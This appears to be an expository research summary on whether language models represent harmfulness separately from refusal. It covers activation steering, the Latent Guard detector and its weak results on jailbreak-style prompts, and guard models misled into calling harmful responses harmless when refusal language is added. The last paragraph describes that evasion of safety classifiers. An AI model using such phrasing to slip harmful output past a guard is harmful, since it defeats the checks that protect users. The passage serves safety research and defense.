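Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless instruction made the models refuse it, so refusals alone could not show that the directions were different. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to the prompt asking whether the instruction could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless instructions from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

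This is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because changing the activations changed the model's judgement. But the separation is less clear without the fixed answers. One of the researchers said in the discussion of their forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that the model may then ignore the question and decline to answer. The harmfulness direction may also include features that merely accompany harm, since it comes from an average difference between two sets of prompts.

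A detector that reads a language model's activations may miss harmful prompts even if the model represents harm well. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard to detect harmful prompts from these activations. On Qwen2, it detected 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But in later tests by Mishra and colleagues, it did little better than guessing on jailbreak-style prompts. The models may not have represented harm reliably in those prompts, or Latent Guard may have read the wrong part of their activations.

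A model's own decisions may also use only part of what it represents. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped the parts of OLMo-3's activations that represented moral content between the requests in 42 matched pairs. As more of this content was swapped, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusals soon levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. Llama's refusals depended on broader moral content, so the result does not apply to all models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also found a separation between refusal and harm in a multilingual model, where the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction in every layer.

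The same distinction could help explain why refusal language leads some guard models to classify harmful responses as harmless. Researchers could take a reading along a guard model's harmfulness direction before and after adding refusal language to a harmful response. If the reading stayed high while the verdict changed to "harmless", the model would still represent the harm but not use that representation in its verdict, and switching off a few components might be enough to restore the right decision. If the reading fell too, the refusal would have altered the representation, and the model would probably need better training data. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of their repair only on the guard models' answers, so their results do not distinguish between these possibilities.
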